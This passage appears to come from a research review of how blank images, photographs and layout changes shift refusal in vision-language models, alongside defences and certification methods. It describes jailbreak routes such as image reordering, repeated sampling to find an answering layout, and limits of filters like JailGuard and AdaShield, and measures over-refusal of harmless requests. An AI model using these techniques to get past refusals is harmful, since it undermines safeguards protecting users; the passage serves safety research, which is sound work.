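Qwen3-VL-2B shows how this works:

| Qwen3-VL-2B | Harmful refused | z(H) | Harmless refused | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
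| Text only | 90.1% | 1.282 | 40.0% | −0.252 | 1.534 | −0.515 |
| Blank image | 96.8% | 1.841 | 74.1% | 0.645 | 1.196 | −1.243 |

The shift is −(−1.243 + 0.515), or about +0.73. z(H) rose by 0.56 and z(F) by 0.90, whereas a change in threshold alone would have moved both equally. The canvas therefore made this model stricter and somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

### Stricter models and looser ones

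The table gives a selection of the 22 settings.

| Setting | Harmful refused, text → blank | Harmless refused, text → blank | Threshold shift | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.76 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.52 | −0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% | +0.03 (not clear) | −0.19 |
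| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.54 | +0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | −0.95 | +0.36 |

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly on both harmful and harmless requests, they rose on both or fell on both. These models behave roughly like Model A in the invented example near the beginning. Pixtral-12B is closer to Model B. With the canvas, it refused half as many harmful requests but no fewer harmless ones, so "looser" describes the change poorly.

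Shifts in opposite directions nearly cancel out across the 22 settings, so the average shift is −0.01 even though the average absolute size is 0.42. An average over many models can therefore hide large changes in individual ones. This may be why an unrelated nature photograph changed the average success rate in MMJailBench by less than one point.

The results don't depend much on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, refusal rates shifted clearly in 18 settings. The 16 settings with clear shifts under both judges each shifted in the same direction under both. But neither judge checked whether the answers were harmful. The Clean LLaVA model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.5 points, which is an upper limit on what an attacker would gain because some of the new answers may be useless.

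### What it is about the image

The shift might have occurred because a blank white canvas is an unusual image to send, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one ordinary photograph, and then with twenty different ones in rotation. Across the settings, the shifts from the canvas correlated at +0.97 with those from the single photograph and at +0.93 with those from the twenty. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, for which the canvas gave a shift of +0.64 and the twenty photographs only +0.12. The photographs were all everyday ones, so this control doesn't show that content never matters. As described earlier, pictures of harmful writing do make models refuse harmless questions.

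Canvas size usually had a limited effect. In 11 of the 12 settings where a smaller canvas was possible, the smallest produced at least 77% of the standard shift. Four small images, with about as many tokens in total as the standard canvas, shifted each model in the same direction as one image did. Some models did respond to the amount of image input. For example, the shift for Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct grew from +0.63 with one canvas to +1.24 with four small ones.

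An image also makes the input longer, by anything from 194 to 4,160 tokens in these tests. To separate length from the image itself, the researchers sent neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. They could do this for 15 of the 17 settings with a clear shift. In nine, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in two it moved it the other way. In the remaining four, it moved the threshold about as far or further, so the cause could be length:

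- Gemma-3-12B
- InternVL3.5-8B, with reasoning on and with reasoning off
- MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off

Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-32B were not tested with the matched filler, but a rougher text control changed refusal in both models more than the blank image did. That leaves 11 settings, half of those tested, in which the presence of an image clearly caused the change in refusal.

In the standard comparison, the filler came before the request, but most models received the image after the request. When the filler was put in the image's position, the image clearly had more effect than the filler in Gemma-3-12B and in InternVL3.5-8B without reasoning. The standard comparison may therefore understate the image's effect relative to the filler in those two models.

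### Where in the model the image acts

In 19 settings, the canvas came after the request in the prompt. These models process tokens from left to right, so the canvas could not have changed how they processed the request. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings, so the effect must arise later, in the canvas's own tokens, the marker tokens that end the user's turn, or the answer.

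Zhang and colleagues next kept the image in the input but blocked every later token from attending to it. If refusal changes only when later tokens draw on the image, this should undo the change.

| Share refused | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
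| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking moved refusals back towards the text-only level in every row, although the Kimi-VL result comes from only 100 requests and could be due to chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking any third of the first 27 layers lowered refusals by 10 to 15 points. Blocking the last nine layers had no effect, apparently because the image had already had its effect on the later tokens by then.

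On harmless requests, MiMo-VL still ended 10 points above its text-only rate and Qwen3-VL-8B 9 points above, even though the blocking left no path from the image to the answer in either model. The difference may come from the blocking itself, or from the image tokens still occupying places in the sequence, which changes the position codes of later tokens.

A third test checked for the effect before the model wrote anything. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that text models have a direction in their internal vectors that controls refusal, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless instructions. Zhang and colleagues computed a similar direction r for each of five models and measured the refusal signal, h · r, where h is the vector at the last input token. They learned how the signal relates to refusal from text-only requests, then used that relationship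 to predict how much the image should change refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Observed change | Predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +27.6 points | +15.4 |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

The signal accounts for most of the change in the Clean LLaVA model and about half of it in Qwen3-VL-8B. For MiMo-VL, the predicted change is in the right direction but impossibly large, because the predicted drop exceeds the 43.6% of harmless requests that the model refused to begin with. In the last two models, refusals rose while the signal barely changed.

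The final test changed the model's internal state directly. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers averaged the difference that the canvas makes at the last input token, in the middle layer:

m = average of (h with image − h with text only)

Without an image, the model refused 44 of 100 harmless requests, and adding m at a single position raised this to 65. With the image, it refused 81, and subtracting m there lowered this to 64. These changes are about half the size of the image's effect. A random vector of the same size changed the counts by at most 5. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, but it comes from one model and only from harmless requests.

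The method comes from Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), who measured the same kind of difference at three layers in each of five models in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. Harmless pictures and pictures used in attacks moved the internal vectors in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. They conclude that the direction mostly encodes that an image is present, which fits the photograph control. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack pictures lowered refusals from 100% to 15.9%, and removing the direction raised them to 61.9%. Removing a random direction had no effect.

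Those figures cover only requests that the model had refused as text, so adding an image could lower refusals but not raise them. Yin and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. When a language model judged the replies instead, the average gain across all five models fell from 41 points to 8, because the judge also counted evasive replies as refusals and so found far more refusals before the intervention.

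### The image's place in the prompt

Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose by similar amounts whether the canvas came before the request (29.6 points) or after it (27.6 points).

Other models are more sensitive to order. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, a paper mainly about attacks, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) found that moving the image from its usual place could make three older models answer more harmful requests. The size of the increase varied greatly between models. Whether the picture showed firearms or flowers made almost no difference. The models gave far fewer harmful answers after further training on harmful and harmless requests with the image in varied places, which suggests that the weakness came from safety training that always put the image in the same place.

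Order also affects how well a model uses the image. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026), InternVL2-8B correctly answered 61.6% of the questions in MMStar, a test of visual understanding, when the image came before the question and 35.5% when it came after. It scored 29.2% without any image. So when a request's harm depends on the image, reordering could change refusals because the model understands the image less well. The blank-image study avoids this problem because its images have no content to understand.

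### Refusing to describe what is visible

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) examined whether a model that declines to answer has stopped using the image. They asked three models ordinary questions about photographs and told them to be cautious and to abstain unless the answer was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question without this instruction, but declined 32% of those from VQAv2 with it.

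To measure the image's influence at layer l, they compared the score of the first word of the reply for the original image and for a heavily blurred copy:

V = score with the original image − score with the blurred image

V stayed substantial when the models abstained, and the paper concludes that the models still had the visual evidence. But V is based on the first word of the response, which is part of the refusal when a model abstains. V therefore shows that the image affects the refusal, not that the model has the right answer available.

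Their intervention is better evidence. When they subtracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors, abstentions on VQAv2 fell from 32% to 9% and correct answers rose from 63% to 81%. Changes to late layers had the most effect. On POPE, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but wrong answers rose by 30 points and correct ones by only 27, so many of the abstentions had been justified. None of these questions was harmful, so the results may not carry over to safety refusals.

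### Why the direction differs

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why an image makes one model stricter and another looser. Earlier explanations cover only the looser models. Liu, Shang and colleagues reported in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of harmful requests as text, 56.87% with a blank image and 61.53% with the original pictures. Nearly all of the increase came from having an image at all. They argued that an image moves the model's internal vectors away from the region in which the language model learned to refuse. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) describes this as a shift towards the side that the model treats as safe, and *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models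 with a larger gap between image and text vectors were less safe. These findings do not explain why a white canvas made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse three quarters of a set of harmless requests.

Training data may be a better explanation. The two LLaVA models in the blank-image study share an architecture, but the Mixed version's training included VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. The Clean version shifted by −0.85 and the Mixed version by +0.48. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, found the same tendency after training two other models on VLGuard. With a white image, refusals of safe instructions rose from 17.62% to 42.15% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.95% to 48.65% for InternVL2.5-8B. They attribute this to the examples, in which the reply to an unsafe image is usually a plain apology. A model trained this way could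 learn to associate images in general with refusing.

This can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B moved by +0.52 in its Instruct version and −0.54 in its Thinking version, and outsiders don't know how their safety training differed. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the thinking version of Kimi-VL became stricter.

Written instructions affect refusal more predictably. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same two formulas to text requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The average threshold was 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. Three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had data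 from only 28 to 30 requests each.

### Does the text or the image decide?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request rather than the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. The earlier paper started with 992 harmful requests and kept the 472 that at least eight of its ten models refused as plain text. Its harmless questions were ordinary ones that models almost always answer. Because refusals were near 100% on one set and near 0% on the other, even a large change in the threshold for refusing would move the percentages only slightly. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion applies to requests that models already agree on refusing. OR-Bench's harmless requests sound risky, so many of them are close enough to the threshold that a small shift changes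 whether a model refuses.

The disputed paper's own data contain the effect. It included a blank image among its conditions, and the formulas above, without the small correction, give these shifts for three models that both studies tested:

| Model | Harmful refused, text → blank | Harmless refused, text → blank | Shift from these figures | Shift in the blank-image study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 6.1% → 15.3% | +0.58 | +0.73 |
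| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 2.0% → 5.3% | +0.36 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 1.1% → 0.9% | −0.10 | +0.09 |

The two smaller models became stricter by similar amounts in both studies, and the largest barely changed in either. Two other models tested in both studies, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each shifted by at most 0.3.

Still, "primarily" is a claim about relative size, so showing that an image matters does not refute it. The blank-image study allows a direct comparison because separation and threshold shift use the same scale. On average across the 22 settings, going from a harmless request to a harmful one moves z by 1.74, while adding a blank image moves it by 0.42 in either direction. The text therefore has about four times the effect, even though the harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones. For the Clean LLaVA model, however, the figures are 1.11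 and 0.85, so adding a blank image has about three-quarters of the effect of making the request harmful.

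## What it would mean for refusal not to depend on layout

Refusal should stay the same when someone attaches a blank image or reshapes a grid of pictures. Software engineers test such properties with metamorphic relations. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains that these are rules for how output should stay the same, or change predictably, when someone alters the input in a controlled way. The tester does not need to know the right answer in advance, only how the answers to the original and altered inputs should relate.

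Some existing tests come close to testing layout. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions seven relations for checking whether a text model's safety behaviour stays consistent. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes VRPTEST, which changes the colour, shape, font and position of the marks that point to something in an image.

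### A definition

Let x be an input, with its images and typed text, and let D(x) be the model's decision to answer or refuse. Let T(x) be the set of rearrangements that leave the meaning of x unchanged. The model is layout-invariant on x if

D(t(x)) = D(x) for every t in T(x)

A model's output is partly random, so in practice the two sides are probabilities of refusal. The set T(x) depends on the input. It may contain all 24 orders for a grid of four holiday photographs, but perhaps only the original order for a four-panel comic.

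A model that refuses everything is layout-invariant, and so is one that answers everything. A useful test therefore also has to check that the model responds to changes that matter. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that give a score s to how well a caption c fits an image I. It replaces the caption with a paraphrase c′ and with a false version c†:

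invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

sensitivity = average of [s(I, c) − s(I, c†)]

A model that gives every caption the same score has a perfect invariance error of 0, but it is useless because its sensitivity is also 0. For refusal, an edit that turns a harmful request into a harmless one corresponds to the false caption.

### Average and worst case

Suppose researchers prepare n harmful requests in k layouts each, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers request i in layout j and 0 otherwise. Then

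average rate = (1 / nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

worst-case rate = (1 / n) Σᵢ maxⱼ aᵢⱼ

The worst-case rate counts a request if any layout works, like the ensemble rate in the comic study. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests under each of five layouts has an average rate of 10%, but its worst-case rate depends on which requests it answers:

| Requests the model answers | Average rate | Answered in at least one layout |
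|---|---|---|
| The same ones in every layout | 10% | 10% |
| Independent from layout to layout | 10% | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% |
| Different ones in every layout | 10% | 50% |

Only the model in the top row is layout-invariant.

The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests that the model refuses, but the average probably matters more for these because an ordinary user sends one picture and accepts the reply. In both cases, researchers need to record misread layouts separately.

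Comparing each request with its own rearranged version shows changes that don't appear in the average refusal rate. If eight harmful requests switch from refused to answered and eight others switch the other way, the rate stays the same although 16 decisions have changed.

Some of those switches would happen without any rearrangement. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a harmful request on each attempt, it has a 41% chance of answering at least once in five attempts at the same layout. The original layout therefore needs as many attempts as all the variants combined, as with the shuffled pictures. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unaltered requests, using a setting that made its wording very random, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for single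 replies to the same requests. In a related experiment, more random settings left the single-reply rate near 20% in most cases but raised the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies, because more requests acquired a small chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) cites work in which success against multimodal models rose predictably with the number of attempts.

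Chance has much less effect on totals over many requests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their text-only and blank-image conditions, the threshold shift changed by at most 0.05 in 14 of 15 settings and by 0.08 in the other. These changes are small compared with the shift's average size of 0.42.

Older work on image classifiers gives an idea of how much the average and the worst case can differ. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height.

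| Rotation and shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One chosen at random | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random ones | 48% |
| Worst of 775 on a grid | 31% |

Training on randomly rotated and shifted photographs raised accuracy on random changes to 69%, but raised worst-case accuracy on the grid to only 33%. Training on the worst of ten changes at each step raised worst-case accuracy to 53%. If refusal behaves similarly, safety training on randomly varied layouts could make refusal more reliable on average but still leave a determined adversary almost as many layouts that avoid it as before.

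### Averaging over arrangements

A system can force its decisions to be invariant by averaging over all arrangements. If p(gx) is the probability that the model refuses arrangement g of the input, and G is the set of arrangements, the average is

P(x) = (1 / |G|) Σ p(gx), summed over every g in G

The system refuses whenever P(x) is above one half. Rearranging the same four pieces gives the same 24 orders whichever order they start in, so P is the same for every starting order, however much the model's answers vary between orders. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) describes this method, which is called group averaging.

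Nine pieces have 362,880 orders. Checking them all at one second each would take more than four days per request. The usual remedy is to sample some orders at random, which gives up exact invariance. With 100 sampled orders, the estimate of P has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a borderline request can still receive different decisions in different layouts.

Averaging also doesn't guarantee that the shared decision is a good one. Suppose a model refuses a harmful picture when it is intact but answers 14 of its 24 arrangements. The average refusal rate is 42%, so the averaged system answers every arrangement, including the intact picture that the model used to refuse. Refusing whenever any arrangement triggers a refusal avoids this problem and is also invariant. But if each arrangement of a harmless picture independently has a 10% chance of being refused, that rule refuses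 the picture 92% of the time.

A method from *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) needs less computation because it averages over only a small set of arrangements chosen to suit each input. In the simplest case, the set contains one arrangement. For example, the system might sort the pieces from dark to light before passing them to the model, so that all 24 orders become the same one. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) warns that such methods can make a smooth function discontinuous. If two pieces are almost equally bright, changing one pixel may swap them and alter the decision. Sorting by brightness would also scramble most intact photographs.

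### Removing order inside the model

Changing the language model itself avoids the repeated runs. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this for text such as the options in a multiple-choice question. Every option starts at the same position number, and no option's tokens can attend to another option's. The text that follows attends to all of them. Order can affect attention only through the position numbers and the rule for which tokens may attend to which. Reordering the options now changes neither, so the output is provably the same for every order.

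The model can no longer use one option as context for another, and it receives position numbers in a pattern that was absent from its training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that this usually affected accuracy no more than reordering the options did in the unmodified model. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, improved accuracy by training models on inputs in this format. *Set-LLM* (2025) builds a similar design into the model and reports that it matched or beat the original models on randomly ordered inputs, with no extra running time.

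These experiments used text. The same approach could stop the order of separate image files from affecting a vision-language model's output, although the model could then no longer identify which picture the user meant by "the first one". The approach would not help with rearrangements inside a single image, because the vision encoder has already recorded where everything is before the language model receives the tokens.

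### What certificates guarantee for image classifiers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a decision. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtains one by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and taking the most frequent class. Let σ be the noise level, p_A a lower bound on that class's share of the noisy copies, and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With z as the bell-curve function from the previous section, the decision cannot change within a distance of

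R = (σ / 2) [z(p_A) − z(p_B)]

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, too little to overturn a large majority.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct decisions for 49% of images at a distance of 0.5 and for 12% at a distance of 3. Layout changes are far larger. Swapping one black pixel with one white pixel in a greyscale picture gives a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Shuffling the quarters of a 224-by-224 greyscale picture gives a distance of about 0.3 × 224 = 67 if each pixel typically changes by 0.3.

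Random rearrangement can replace random noise. *Text-CRS* (2023) shuffles words within groups and certifies text classifiers against reordering, up to a limit set by the size of the groups. A similar certificate for picture fragments would require a model that decides correctly on most shuffled versions, but comprehension drops quickly as the fragments get smaller.

Patch certificates cover any change at all, as long as it stays within a small square. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, improved a method from *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). They classify a 224-pixel-wide image 224 times, each time hiding everything except one column 19 pixels wide, and count the votes. A square m pixels wide can touch at most

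Δ = m + b − 1

of these views, where b is the column width. For a 32-pixel square, Δ is 50. The square could at worst take 50 votes from the leading class and give them to the runner-up, so the decision is certain if the lead exceeds 100. A vote of 165 to 59 passes, and 160 to 64 does not. Their largest model classified 69.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.8% without the defence, and it had certified correct decisions for 38.3% against squares covering 2% of the image.

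Such a guarantee works for the sticky-note problem if the note is small. It does not protect against a shuffled picture, because shuffling changes every column. It would also be hard to use on a request rendered as an image, since a column 19 pixels wide contains only a letter or two of each line.

### Extensions to vision-language models

A vision-language model produces sentences, so two refusals in different words would count as different outputs. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solved this by having a second model label each reply as harmful or harmless and then applying smoothing to the labels. They tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests, adding noise to the image but not the text. With 100 noisy copies, certification took 2.8 seconds on four processors, and the certified distance was about half of what 10,000 copies gave. The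 certificate applies to the majority label over the noisy copies, whereas a user would normally receive a reply to the original image.

The proof allows for an imperfect judge. If the judge mislabels a share ε of both kinds of reply and labels a share q as harmless, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q at 90% and ε at 5%, p is 94%, so ignoring the judge's errors is the cautious choice. This assumes the judge errs at the same rate in both directions, which real judges may not do. On harmful requests, the judges in the comic study flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 18.3% of harmful ones. At those rates, a model whose replies were harmless 45% of the time would appear harmless 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.183 = 51% of the time, and with enough samples the method would certify the wrong label.

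*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers changes to the image and the text together. They prove that separate certificates for the two cannot simply be combined. They tested LLaVA-Guard, a filter that labels inputs as safe or unsafe, on memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Among the 100 examples for which at least one method could certify anything, the certificate covered an average image distance of 3.76 along with one token added to the end of the text. When the adversary could replace tokens anywhere, it covered only a third of a token on average, because changing one or two words is often enough to change whether a request is harmful.

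Certifying these guarantees for one input took about 500 seconds by default. The system also treats an input as unsafe if the filter labels more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies of it unsafe, so false alarms are likely unless the filter almost never errs on noisy harmless inputs.

Neither method certifies anything about rearranged panels or fragments. According to the March 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, certifying a whole multimodal model, including how it follows instructions, is still a challenge.

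### When the arrangement is part of the meaning

Every method above needs someone to specify in advance which changes preserve the meaning. That is fairly easy for noise but often not for layout, because a caption applies to the picture above it, panels have a reading order, and "the cup on the left" is a different cup after a flip. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), for example, models receive two photographs of a scene and have to identify how the camera moved between them, so swapping the photographs should reverse the answer. GPT-5 reversed its answer in 59.7% of 300 cases, where guessing would give 50%. A model that always gave the same answer in both orders would be perfectly invariant to the swap but wrong at least half the time.

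*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines the conflict between two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if a meaningless change alters its decision, and too invariant if its decision stays the same after a meaningful change. The researchers used handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One model was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness. When the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human readers on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but the limit allowed changes that turned one digit into another.

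A perfect measure of similarity would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, a program could classify any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Something similar probably holds for layout, because anyone who could always tell whether a rearrangement had made a harmful image harmless would already have solved much of the problem of recognising harm.

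The conflict is less severe when the permitted changes are meaningless. In the digit experiments, robust models agreed with people more often when their training included small rotations and shifts, although they still did worse than an undefended model. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that this kind of training can improve both accuracy and spatial robustness. A developer could therefore begin with changes that almost never alter meaning, such as wider margins, another font or an attached blank image, and judge changes to panel order case by case.

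### Invariance in the judgement of harm only

Refusal may need less invariance than this conflict suggests. Moving a price on a menu changes the right answer to "What does the soup cost?" but gives no reason to refuse the question. If m(x) is what the model takes the input to mean and h is its judgement of whether answering would be harmful, the requirement is only that

h(m(t(x))) = h(m(x))

for rearrangements that leave the harm unchanged, even when m(t(x)) and m(x) differ. The model can keep track of left and right for its answers while its refusals ignore them. The digit results do not rule this out, because they concern a classifier's final decision and, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, imply nothing about its internal features. The certificate from Seferis and colleagues already has this form, since it fixes the harmful-or-harmless label and lets the wording vary.

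Some harm depends on the arrangement itself. For example, a poster might show two pairs of cleaning products, one captioned "safe to mix" and the other "never mix". Swapping the captions would make the advice dangerous, even though the products stay in place and the wording is unchanged. A model that ignored token order altogether, as Qi and colleagues suspected of LLaVA-1.5, might treat both posters alike and still score perfectly on a test made only of harmless rearrangements. The test would also need to include the swapped poster and fail the model if its decision stayed the same.

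## Defences, their measured effect and their cost

A developer can check or change an image before the model receives it, adjust the model itself, or screen the reply. Each approach can lower the attack success rate but can also make the model less useful. Studies usually measure this loss of usefulness by testing accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. *DUAL-Bench* observes that researchers have largely overlooked over-refusal. A model can stay accurate on ordinary questions and still refuse many harmless requests that sound risky.

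Most tests with harmful requests use FigStep or MM-SafetyBench, which cover only a few layouts, and most of the models tested are fairly small open ones from 2023 to 2025.

### Turning the image into text

The most direct defence against a request rendered as an image is to run a text-recognition program on the image and pass the transcript to an ordinary text filter. Font, colour and position then matter only if they stop the program from reading the words. On the deliberately degraded images in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026), one such program got 65.9% of the words right. If the program were equally likely to misread any word, a filter that relies on detecting a single word would miss it about a third of the time.

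Giving the model the transcript instead of the picture could backfire. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, jailbreak prompts worked far better on GPT-4o as typed text than as pictures, so transcribing them would have helped the attacker. Transcription would have helped the defender slightly with the plainly worded requests in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. A transcript also loses most of the layout, such as which caption belongs to which panel.

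A defence based on captions can handle images that contain no text. ECSO, a method from 2024, first lets the model answer and then asks it whether its own reply is harmful. If so, the model describes the image and answers again from the description alone. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave unsafe replies to FigStep requests with and without ECSO. With ECSO, the rate fell from 61.6% to 15.0% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, but only from 58.6% to 37.4% for the 7B version and from 41.6% to 35.2% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. When the typed prompt also pressed the model to comply, the rate for LLaVA-1.5 7B fell only from 62.0% to 59.0%.

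ECSO reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on VQAv2 only slightly, from 78.51% to 78.39%, presumably because most harmless replies pass the self-check and the model keeps the picture. The tests did not include shuffled pictures or comics. A description of a shuffled picture can only be as good as the model's understanding of it, and if the model overlooks the harm in its own reply, the picture is never replaced with a description.

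### Comparing answers over altered copies

JailGuard makes several altered copies of a request, runs the model on each, and flags the request if the replies differ too much. The idea is that a small change to an attack often turns the model's answer into a refusal. QuISE, described earlier, applies a similar comparison to misleading labels.

A simplified version shows which attacks this can catch. If the model answers each of k copies independently with probability p, the chance that all k decisions agree is

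pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

With four copies and p = 0.5, all four decisions agree 12.5% of the time, so the method usually detects the attack. It usually misses the attack at p = 0.95, because the decisions then agree 81% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests, so the method also raises false alarms on those near the refusal threshold.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that JailGuard lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 36.3% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 36.5% to 30.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. The main comparison also included a collection of jailbreaks and images with pixel noise, but no set of rearranged pictures. JailGuard looks for differences between the replies to altered copies of an input, so a layout that works reliably should be hard for it to detect. Altering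 a menu or a comic can also change its meaning, in which case the replies should differ even without an attack.

### Safety prompts and trained borders

AdaShield is the written instruction to check for harm that Tan and colleagues tried on comics. Its static version has fixed wording, and its adaptive version varies the wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both versions in *DAVSP* with their own method, which puts a trained border around the picture and also uses the static instruction. A judge model labelled the replies. LLaVA-Bench scores open-ended answers to harmless questions about pictures.

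| Defence | LLaVA-1.5 13B, FigStep success | LLaVA-1.5 13B, LLaVA-Bench | Qwen2-VL-7B, FigStep success | Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 69.8 | 26.4% | 83.0 |
| AdaShield, static | 55.8% | 63.6 | 3.2% | 73.6 |
| AdaShield, adaptive | 36.6% | 61.2 | 1.8% | 71.2 |
| DAVSP | 15.8% | 63.6 | 0.8% | 75.2 |

The static instruction barely changed attack success on FigStep for LLaVA-1.5 13B, but lowered it from 55.2% to 0.6% for the 7B version. The smaller model may be refusing almost everything, and the paper reports no score on harmless questions that would rule this out. Similar defences sharply increased refusals of harmless comics, which is a reason to suspect over-refusal here too.

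DAVSP shrinks the picture and puts it in the middle of a canvas of the original size:

input = m ⊙ δ + resized picture

Here δ holds the trained pixels, m is 1 in the border and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A 30-pixel border on each side of LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel canvas leaves a picture 276 pixels wide, so letters in the original must be about 22% larger to reach the encoder at the same size.

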